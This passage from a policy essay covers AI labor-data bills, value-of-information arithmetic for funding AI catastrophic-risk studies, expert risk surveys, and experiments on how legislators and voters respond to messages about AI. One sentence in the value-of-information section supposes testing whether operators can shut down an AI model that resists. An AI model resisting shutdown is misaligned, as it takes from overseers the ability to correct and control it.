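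That may also be why the agreement has achieved so little. Congress told BLS in 2019 to plan how to collect data on automation and AI, and the resulting report found that policymakers lacked the data they needed, according to the financial site Traders Union. Seven years later, witnesses were still making the same complaint. In August 2026 the PREPARE Act was still in committee, Allwork.Space reported, and it will expire unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. The shared demand for data has led to several bills and a hearing, but apparently no law or dedicated money.

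Combining data collection with a more contentious subject has not helped either. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, included rules on layoffs and federal monitoring of the labor market, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. Fisher Phillips, an employers' law firm, noted in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* that labor advocates, civil society groups and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft. The firm thought it unlikely to advance before the August recess.

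### Pressure on the people who count jobs

All of these plans depend on agencies that are losing staff. On the day of the Senate hearing, *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reported that cuts had hit BLS and the Census Bureau hard and that replacing the lost expertise would take time. Representative Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat, called for a September hearing on the losses and on vacant leadership posts (Heckman, 2026, *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny*). *Consequences of austerity*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, argues that budget cuts were already making BLS's numbers less reliable. The PREPARE Act would add questions to five surveys but provide no money for them.

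Damage from political pressure could be harder to repair than a budget shortfall. On August 1, 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed that numbers in that day's jobs report were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The Hawley–Warner bill would have a later commissioner publish a count of AI layoffs every quarter. A president who had promoted AI might not welcome a sharp rise in that count. Critics would find it hard to trust even an honest low count after a commissioner had been fired over unwelcome numbers.

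### Assessments that do not need Congress

Private groups have started their own work. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, and Paul Ryan, a former Republican speaker of the House, lead the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute host it. Its members plan to spend about a year writing policy "playbooks" for several possible futures, in time to influence presidential candidates.

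The commission can begin without waiting for Congress, and Raimondo and Ryan can probably get both parties to listen. But they can't make companies hand over hiring records, and no agency has to respond to their recommendations. The commission is also asking philanthropists, companies and individuals for money, so businesses with an interest in its conclusions could help fund its work. A commission created by law could still depend on voluntary data, but Congress could give it legal powers and require agencies to respond to its recommendations.

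Britain has shown that a government can do a basic assessment cheaply. In November 2023 the Department for Education published a report on AI's impact on jobs and training. Analysts adapted an American method that compares what AI can do with the abilities each occupation needs, and found that professional jobs were more exposed, particularly in finance, law and business management. They did not need employers to explain any layoffs. But the method does not distinguish between jobs that AI may replace and jobs that it may make more productive. The PREPARE Act's surveys and job-flow data would track what happens to workers.

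### Relief before measurement

By autumn 2026 some members of Congress had decided not to wait for better numbers. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed an AI Horizon Fund, paid for by the industry, to support training and a stronger safety net. Raimondo urged legislators to "begin to act now" in an endorsement published with the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), although the commission she co-chairs had not finished its work. McEntarfer, the fired commissioner of labor statistics, also welcomed the bill. Relief may appeal to legislators because, as Healy and Malhotra found, voters reward it more than preparation.

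Two other Democratic proposals do not depend on knowing which layoffs AI caused. In August, Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a tax on large AI companies to pay for new jobs in areas such as housing and child care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). In October, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed doubling unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

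The PREPARE Act would give the Labor Department two years to publish a study of how a relief program could decide who had lost a job to AI. A program triggered by total unemployment would not have to decide this, and it would also help people who lost their jobs for other reasons. But it might not start if one occupation collapsed while the rest of the economy was hiring. The trigger would also leave out people who had given up looking for work, because the official unemployment rate does not count them.

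## The economic argument for paying for a study

A study of job losses or catastrophes is worth paying for if its findings could lead to a better decision. For example, knowing which jobs were lost to AI would help a government run a relief program limited to the workers who held them, but not a program triggered by total unemployment.

### What a study is worth

The value of information is the expected result of deciding after a study minus the expected result of deciding without one. *The Value of Information* (Masinter, 2020) describes this as essentially a cost-benefit analysis of the decision to gather more information. A government should pay for a study if this value is greater than the study's price.

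In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 billion. Its probability is either 5 percent or 0.1 percent, and the government thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the higher figure is right. A $10 billion policy would halve the probability.

Without a study, the government has to use the average probability, which is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.59%. Halving that probability reduces the expected loss by 0.295% × $1,000 billion, or $2.95 billion. This is less than the policy costs, so the government rejects the policy.

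A perfect study would reveal which probability is right. If it is 5 percent, the policy prevents $25 billion of expected losses, and the government adopts it for a net gain of $15 billion. If it is 0.1 percent, the policy prevents only $0.5 billion, and the government still rejects it. The study is therefore worth 0.1 × $15 billion = $1.5 billion.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study reports high risk 60 percent of the time when the risk is high and 5 percent when it is low, and the government adopts the policy whenever the study reports high risk.

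| True probability | Study's result | Chance | Net gain from the decision | Contribution to the study's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Alarm | 0.060 | $15 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 5% | No alarm | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | Alarm | 0.045 | −$9.5 billion | −$0.43 billion |
| 0.1% | No alarm | 0.855 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | | About $0.47 billion |

This study is worth almost half a billion dollars even though it misses the danger four times out of ten. Its value is more sensitive to false alarms than to misses, because the low-risk case is nine times as likely as the high-risk one. If the false alarm rate rose above about 10.5 percent, the government would do better to ignore the study.

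If the government would never act on the result, the study is worth nothing in every row of the table. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the government would act on an alarm, the study is worth a tenth of its full value, or $47 million. That is still more than four times the maximum Congress allowed for CAISI in 2026.

The policy pays for itself only if the probability is above 2 percent. Even if the danger is severe and its probability uncertain, a study of that probability has value only if it could move the government's estimate across that line. If the two candidate probabilities were 5 and 3 percent, the government should adopt the policy either way, and the study would add nothing. It would also add nothing if they were 1 and 0.1 percent, because the government should reject the policy in both cases.

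*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applied this approach to research on global catastrophic risks, using two types of near-Earth object as examples. Barrett's version measures how much more risk a government could remove per dollar if it knew more, so nobody has to put a dollar value on human lives. But a finance ministry choosing between a study and a hospital will still want a common unit for comparing them.

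### Jones's estimate for AI

The example assumes the cost of the catastrophe. Economists who want a realistic figure often start with how much money people accept in exchange for small risks of death, for instance in the extra wages for dangerous jobs. US agencies use such evidence to value preventing one death at around $10 million.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied that value to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to the average American, more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income each year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality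 rate of around 0.3 percent, though Jones does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

His model has a representative person who divides income between consumption, c, and reducing the risk, x. The person chooses x to maximize:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, and βV is the discounted value of the rest of the person's life. At the best level of spending, the last dollar does equal good in either use. This leads to a simple formula for s, the share of income to spend on reducing the risk:

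s / (1 − s) = η × δ × value of life

The effectiveness term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption and is about 180 for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so it could be worth spending almost that share of GDP on reducing the risk.

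The full version allows for risk that no amount of money can remove:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk without any spending is δ₀, the fraction of that risk that spending can remove is φ, and α measures how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or roughly $4.4 trillion for the United States. The table shows what happens when one input changes.

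| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1 percent of the runs, at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, and somewhere in between in the remaining 1.8 percent.

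That split is a better argument for a study than the average is. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best amount to spend falls to zero if the risk is below about 0.24 percent, or if either the removable share of the risk or the effectiveness of spending is a fifth of its baseline value. A government that does not know which side of these thresholds it is on could waste hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or fail to spend them when it should.

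The model's weakest inputs are those for effectiveness. The value of life is based on decades of research into wages and safety, but the assumption that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk uses a round number. The model also doesn't specify what the money would buy. It is hard to imagine how a government could usefully spend $4.4 trillion a year on AI safety, so the result is better read as a sign that current spending is probably too low than as a budget.

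Growiec and Prettner (2025) estimate in *The Economics of p(doom)* that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even at the low level of risk they attribute to Yann LeCun. Their estimate assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain, so it measures the value of complete safety, which nobody is offering.

### Ordinary cost-benefit rules

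*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, tries to persuade governments using the rules that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. It rejects a more ambitious argument, popular among longtermist philosophers, that preventing extinction matters overwhelmingly because of all the people who could live in the future. That argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept such sacrifices.

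One economic argument starts from the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The probabilities come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk stays constant. An average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

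Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit at 7 percent a year for ten years:

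330 million × 0.055% × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80 percent of the benefits, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test even if it ignores the benefits to future generations and the rest of the world. Under less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5 percentage point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

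This result depends most on the size of the assumed cut in risk. Using the department's main value of life and a 3 percent discount rate multiplies the benefit by about 2.5, while raising the cut from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points multiplies it by five. The evidence for even the smaller cut is thin. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many versions of the world that fit what people know today, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They judge that to be a low bar, and it may be, but nobody has tried the package.

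The package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, out of itemized costs of about $320 billion. Pandemic measures make up most of the rest, so the package as a whole could be worth funding even if the AI research were not. But on the same cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans would cover the $10 billion if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 52,000. A decade of serious work could plausibly do that much, though this would be very hard to check.

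Neither paper solves the problem of competing dangers. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, whose work the American Economic Association summarizes, argue that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together, because each one affects which other risks are worth taking. A country might find that ten policies are each worth 8 percent of its income, but it could not sensibly pay for all ten. An official study that covers only AI can establish what a measure would achieve, but not whether the money would do more good against pandemics.

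### How far apart the experts are

Both calculations depend on expert estimates of risk, which vary widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the group's answers and reasons and could revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that, within five years, each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions.

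On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The average for dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That interval shows the uncertainty in the average, not the range of opinion. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

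The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a higher threshold, asking its expert panel about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The table compares answers to several such questions, but the events, dates and respondents all differ, so the answers don't measure the same thing.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
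|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Specialists in AI risk | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 22 experts and forecasters chosen because they disagreed | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% among the concerned, 0.12% among the skeptical |

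In the last row, the estimates of two well-informed groups differ by a factor of more than 160. The skeptics were mainly superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, while the concerned participants were all specialists in the subject. Specialists know more about AI, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

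Estimates of AI risk can depend as much on who is asked as on what they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median probability of about 50 percent that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent. People who attend an event on extinction are presumably more worried than most. Expert surveys have the same problem to some degree, because people concerned about AI risk are more likely to volunteer for them.

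### Are the probabilities invented?

Ord's 10 percent estimate of the risk from AI is the product of two personal judgments, a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a century and a 20 percent chance that it leads to catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley call the estimates for AI the most speculative of the three risks they consider. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them.

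A government that turns down the $10 billion policy in the invented example is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 2 percent, even if it refuses to name a probability. To decide, it needs only good reason to think the true chance is above or below 2 percent, not a precise figure.

This reply works better for some policies than for others. Using Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, their package must cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points to break even. That is about 3 percent of the total risk if Ord's estimates are right, but about a third if they are ten times too high. An error of that size is entirely possible, and few people would be confident that the package could remove a third of the risk.

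Sometimes a government can avoid the speculative part of the argument. Shulman and Thornley note that their pandemic measures would be worth the cost even if they only prevented pandemics like Covid-19, which have a historical record. The case on AI may similarly be made with smaller disasters. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. These two groups are much closer than the concerned and the skeptical were on extinction.

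### Would a study narrow the disagreement?

Wide disagreement among experts raises the potential value of a study, because it means that the government's current estimate could be badly wrong, but the study must be able to reduce that disagreement. After three rounds of discussion, the experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues still disagreed widely about catastrophes, so a fourth round would probably add little. Even if experts agreed, uncertainty would remain. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes forecasts by 339 experts, found that disagreement between them accounted for only about half of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

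New test results are a more promising way to change risk estimates than further discussion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The specialists said the risk would be substantially higher if AI models met certain performance standards. An official testing body can find out whether a model meets such a standard, so its results could change estimates of the risk.

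A study can also be valuable without changing anyone's estimate of the danger. Suppose everyone agrees on a 3 percent chance of the $1,000 billion catastrophe, but the $10 billion policy has only an even chance of working. If it works, it halves the risk and prevents $15 billion of expected losses, a net gain of $5 billion. On average it prevents only $7.5 billion, less than its cost, so the government rejects it. A perfect study of whether the policy works would be worth 0.5 × $5 billion = $2.5 billion, more than the perfect study of the probability in the first example. Barrett's approach covers this kind of uncertainty too. For AI, such a study might test whether operators can shut down a model that resists, or how quickly an electric utility can cut off its power.

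### When study replaces action

Campaigners who think the danger is already clear enough say more research gives governments an excuse to wait. Rayner called this use of research "displacement". Saeri and colleagues end their survey by calling for "urgent, concrete action rather than further delay".

Governments also have a respectable case for waiting. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a think tank, pointed out in comments on federal rules for cost-benefit analysis that regulators can defer a decision as well as make or reject it. Deferring keeps the money unspent until the government knows more. But Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a powerful technology if its harm is irreversible. By that reasoning, a government that wants to wait for a study might also ask developers to wait.

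Whether a study is worth funding can depend on how long it takes. If the two probabilities in the original example, 5 percent and 0.1 percent, were equally likely, adopting the policy at once would be worth $2.75 billion after costs. An instant, perfect study would raise this to $7.5 billion, because the government would not waste money on the policy if the risk were low. But if the study takes time, the danger is the same in each of the next ten years, and the government does nothing while it waits, then each year of waiting loses a tenth of the policy's benefit.

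| Choice | Expected net gain |
|---|---|
| Adopt the policy now | $2.75 billion |
| Wait two years for a perfect study | $5 billion |
| Wait five years for a perfect study | $1.25 billion |

The study is worth waiting for only if it takes less than about four years. That limit would be shorter if the study were less accurate or the danger were growing.

The objection that study replaces action is therefore valid when no plausible finding would change the decision, or when the losses from waiting exceed the value of the findings. It clearly applies to a government that delays cheap pandemic measures until it has a better estimate of extinction risk, because those measures are justified without one. It also applies to delaying disaster plans that do not depend on the cause of the disaster.

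The charge is weaker against studies of expensive or restrictive AI policies, such as a long ban on training new models. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about "pragmatic" mitigations in general, not which safeguards would work or what they would cost. They accept that the experts may have imagined different policies. The survey gives governments a reason to look urgently for effective measures, but it cannot show that a particular measure is worth its cost.

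A government can often adopt the cheap measures now while it tests the costly ones. Masinter suggests using the value of information to limit how much environmental research US agencies must do before going ahead with a project, and the same limit could apply to AI. Before commissioning a study, a minister could state which findings would lead to which decisions. In the original example, the minister might promise to adopt the policy if the estimated probability is above 2 percent. If the minister cannot name any finding that would change the government's plans, the money would be better spent on something else.

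## Experiments on what persuades legislators and voters

People who brief senior officials disagree about whether to speak of catastrophe or choose milder words. Case histories can't settle this, because nobody knows how the same official would have reacted to a different message. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to receive different messages. If the groups' responses differ by more than chance would produce, the messages are the likely reason.

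Most experiments on officials concern other subjects, such as rent control and tax letters, so they are only indirect evidence about what persuades them on AI. Researchers also measure very different outcomes. Some count clicks, some ask officials what they believe, and a few check months later whether a government acted.

### Stories and facts about AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages with an invitation to a webinar on AI policy that December. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was mistakenly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information with fact sheets, and the rest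 only described the think tank. Some emails framed AI as a matter of economic and technological competition, and others as a matter of ethics and social effects.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether people in the office clicked on a link to the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain description of the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, which surprised them because AI policy is so technical. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition, regardless of party.

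Both percentages are relative increases. If 5 percent of offices had responded to the plain description, for example, a 34 percent increase would raise that to only 6.7 percent. A click also takes only a few seconds, commits nobody to anything, and may come from an aide.

Legislators in well-staffed legislatures engaged more than those in legislatures that meet for only a month or so a year. Legislators also engaged more in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI. The first finding is a problem for campaigners, because the legislatures that most need outside information may be the least able to take it in.

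The experiment took place about a year before ChatGPT came out, and neither of its frames was about catastrophe. AI was still new to most legislators, and the parties had hardly formed positions on it. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes early American AI policymaking as seemingly bipartisan and examines what can make such an issue partisan. An email about the ethics of AI might get a more partisan response in 2026 than it did in 2021.

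Stories can also reduce state legislators' support for a policy, as Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues found when they tested messages about public investment in childcare (*When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, 2021). This doesn't contradict the AI experiment, because an aide may open an email for its story and the legislator may still dislike the proposal inside. A high click rate is therefore poor evidence of support.

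Stories have done better with the public. *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023) reports an online experiment with about 6,000 people that tested two ways of teaching them about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law. Plain information about the law barely strengthened people's belief that the government responds to citizens, while a short fictional film about climate campaigners strengthened it about seven times as much. The film also raised donations to lobbying organizations by 19 percent, while the information alone had no effect on climate advocacy. The film showed ordinary people getting results, so campaigners cannot assume that a frightening story about AI would have the same effects.

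### How officials respond to expert opinion

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested the common complaint that politicians accept expert advice only when it suits them. Lee surveyed 690 local and state policymakers in the United States, including some legislative staff, about needle exchanges for drug users, a ban on genetically modified foods, and rent control. Some respondents first read one sentence about what university experts had concluded. Lee then asked respondents what share of experts held that view and whether they themselves supported the policy.

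The table shows how much that sentence changed the answers. Both measures run from 0 to 100, and higher numbers are closer to the experts' position.

| Experts' conclusion | Change in belief about what experts think | Change in the official's own policy position |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges do not increase drug use | +10 | +4 (could be chance) |
| GM foods are safe to eat | +8 | +8 |
| Rent control does not increase the overall availability of affordable housing | +14 | +9 |

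An effect of 8 or 9 points is about half a step on a seven-point scale from strong support to strong opposition, which is respectable for one sentence. Republicans and Democrats moved by similar amounts, even when the experts' view was awkward for their party. But people who already agreed with the experts had little room to move closer, so Lee accepted that comparing the groups cannot rule out some partisan bias. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reran the analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and found it almost perfectly reproducible.

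Officials changed their beliefs about experts more readily than their own positions. After the first round, Lee showed the same sentence to the officials who had not seen it and asked them again. On rent control, those who had most underestimated the agreement among economists raised their estimate by about 38 points, but officials who had supported rent control moved only about 8 points toward opposing it. In *Does Expert Opinion Matter to Politicians?*, a summary for the American Political Science Association, Gaines writes that officials who initially agreed least with the experts changed their preferences most. The detailed results support this only weakly, because officials who had disagreed with the experts moved more than those who had already agreed, but not reliably more than those who had been undecided.

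This is encouraging for anyone who wants officials to listen to experts, but it depends on the experts agreeing. Experts disagree sharply about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, so campaigners cannot honestly tell legislators that experts have concluded it is likely. They could say that people who disagree about the danger still want more research on it, which is true of some prominent skeptics. Nobody has tested whether that weaker claim would persuade anyone.

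Officials may also handle uncertain evidence badly. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. According to World Bank slides on the work, the sample included 180 people from the two banks' workshops and 68 who took part afterwards. The policymakers, researchers and practitioners in the study predicted the effects of development programs and then saw results from real evaluations.

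Policymakers started out more optimistic about the programs than the other participants, and more certain, although they said they knew less about the programs. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also paid relatively little attention to how precise a result was. Suppose an official expects a training program to raise wages by 10 percent, and a study puts the effect at 2 percent. The official should largely abandon the original guess if the plausible range is 1 to 3 percent, but has learned very little if it is −15 to 19 percent. People who neglect precision react to both results in much the same way.

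If officials treat evidence on AI like this, they may give a rough guess about extinction nearly as much weight as a careful test of what a model can do. An official with high hopes for AI may also underreact to an alarming finding. Both predictions are extrapolated from development programs, where good news means a policy works. With AI, an official may see a low estimate of danger as good news, or may welcome a high one because it supports a bill they already want.

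Experiments in Brazil were somewhat more encouraging. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes work with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities. The officials guessed how much an early childhood program would improve children's test scores. They could then learn what a study had found by giving up some of their tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States.

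The officials were willing to pay about $36 on average, and paid more for larger studies. They did not care whether the research came from a rich or a poor country. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates part of the way toward it, though about a quarter did not change their estimates at all. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that the officials favored good news or results that confirmed what they already thought, but the experiment was not precise enough to rule this out.

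The $36 shows that a mayor may be personally curious about research. But the mayors gave up their own lottery tickets, whereas a government has to take the money for a study from something else in its budget.

### From a changed belief to a changed decision

Hjort and colleagues' second experiment tested whether evidence changes what governments do. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention in 2016 to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 percent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local tax officials whether their municipality was sending such letters.

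In the group with no invitation, 32 percent of municipalities were sending the letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Most of the invited mayors did not attend, so an invitation raised it by only about 3.8 points (0.379 × 10). An organizer would have had to invite around 26 mayors to get one more municipality to adopt the letters, which is still a small effort for a change that lasted more than a year.

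The session may have worked for reasons other than the evidence it presented. Some mayors may not have heard of the letters before, or the session may have reminded them that unpaid taxes were a problem. Hjort and colleagues think the research itself mattered, partly because a reminder alone might also have led mayors to adopt financial incentives for paying, another common policy, and they did not. A trusted association of municipalities also hosted the event, and mayors might respond less to a think tank or a journalist.

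Mayors who could not run again were as likely to attend as other mayors, and appeared equally likely to adopt the reminder letters. This counts against the idea that officials use evidence only when it helps them win votes. But reminder letters cost little, bring in money and offend hardly anyone, whereas a study of catastrophic AI risk costs money and may report something the official does not want to hear.

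Governments often fail to use evidence even when they helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up on 73 randomized trials run from 2015 to 2019 by 67 departments in 30 US cities. The departments worked with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to letters, emails and other communications. The cities later adopted the tested version in 27 percent of cases.

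The strength of the evidence did little to predict which ideas cities adopted. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25 percent of the ideas that had appeared to make things worse. The best predictor was whether the department already sent the letter or email before the trial. If it did, the new wording could go into the next year's version, whereas someone had to add a new letter to the department's routine.

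DellaVigna and colleagues checked whether the cost of new letters explained this pattern by looking at electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They found the same pattern, so they attributed it mostly to organizational inertia. Researchers and officials who had tried to predict the results overestimated how closely adoption would follow the evidence.

Lack of information cannot explain this, because the departments had taken part in the trials. If studies of AI risk face the same inertia, it should be easier to get a government to extend something it already does than to start something new. Adding a few AI questions to an existing workplace survey, or a scenario to a risk register, would need no new office or deadline. The comparison is loose, since rewording a parking letter is much simpler than assessing loss of control. But an existing research center also made it easier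 to commission the RAND assessment.

### Extinction, jobs and children

Experiments on voters appear to give conflicting results on whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilize the public to demand rules on AI, surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

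Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. Jobs scored highest as a topic, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk scored lowest.

The researchers offer three psychological explanations: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these explains reactions to AI. Their summary calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result, because it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

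Three messages are also a very small sample of a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, in which someone describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was neutral. A different set of extinction messages might also have scored better or worse.

The winning themes also have drawbacks. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to broader rules that would also help against catastrophes, such as independent audits and safety tests before release, but they admit it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Studies could end up similarly narrow if, for example, a legislator responds to worried parents by ordering a report on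 children and chatbots that does not cover loss of control.

Roniger, then a master's student at Oxford, got more encouraging results for messages about extinction. For *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, she randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI could cause catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, and the fourth was a control group. One article described only the dangers, one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

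- **Perceived risk.** The fearful article raised it most. The share of people who called the risk extremely high was 9 percent, against 2 percent in the control group.
- **Support for a federal AI regulator.** All three articles increased it. The hopeful one did best on average, but the differences between the articles could easily be chance.
- **Support for a six-month pause in some AI development.** The fearful article had the strongest effect.
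- **Plans to read or talk more about the subject.** The fearful and hopeful articles both increased these slightly.

The results suggest that people need to believe both that the danger is real and that regulation would work before they support it. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and thought regulation would be more effective, which may explain why it did at least as well as the frightening one. Roniger warns against basing firm recommendations on the study. She tested many outcomes without clear hypotheses, so some of the findings are likely due to chance. She also used only one article for each mood, so other differences between the articles could explain the results.

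These results conflict less than they seem to, because Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with one another, while Roniger compared articles with a control group. Suppose 2 percent of people would sign a petition without any message, 6 percent after reading about extinction, and 10 percent after reading about children. The extinction message would rank below the one about children but still triple the number of signatures. An article also has room to explain how a catastrophe might happen, unlike a one-line message.

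The experiments also measured different outcomes. Someone can be persuaded that AI is dangerous, and tell a pollster that a regulator is a good idea, without wanting to write to a representative. If that is common, messages about extinction could change opinions while messages about jobs and children produce more letters. Neither experiment shows this directly, because neither counted real letters or signatures.

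People who accept the danger may still care who deals with it. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* tested media items on Americans and Dutch people. Those who became more aware of the risk broadly supported government involvement in regulating AI, but did not necessarily support a military role. Voters may therefore respond differently to a proposed study by the Pentagon than to one by a civilian agency.

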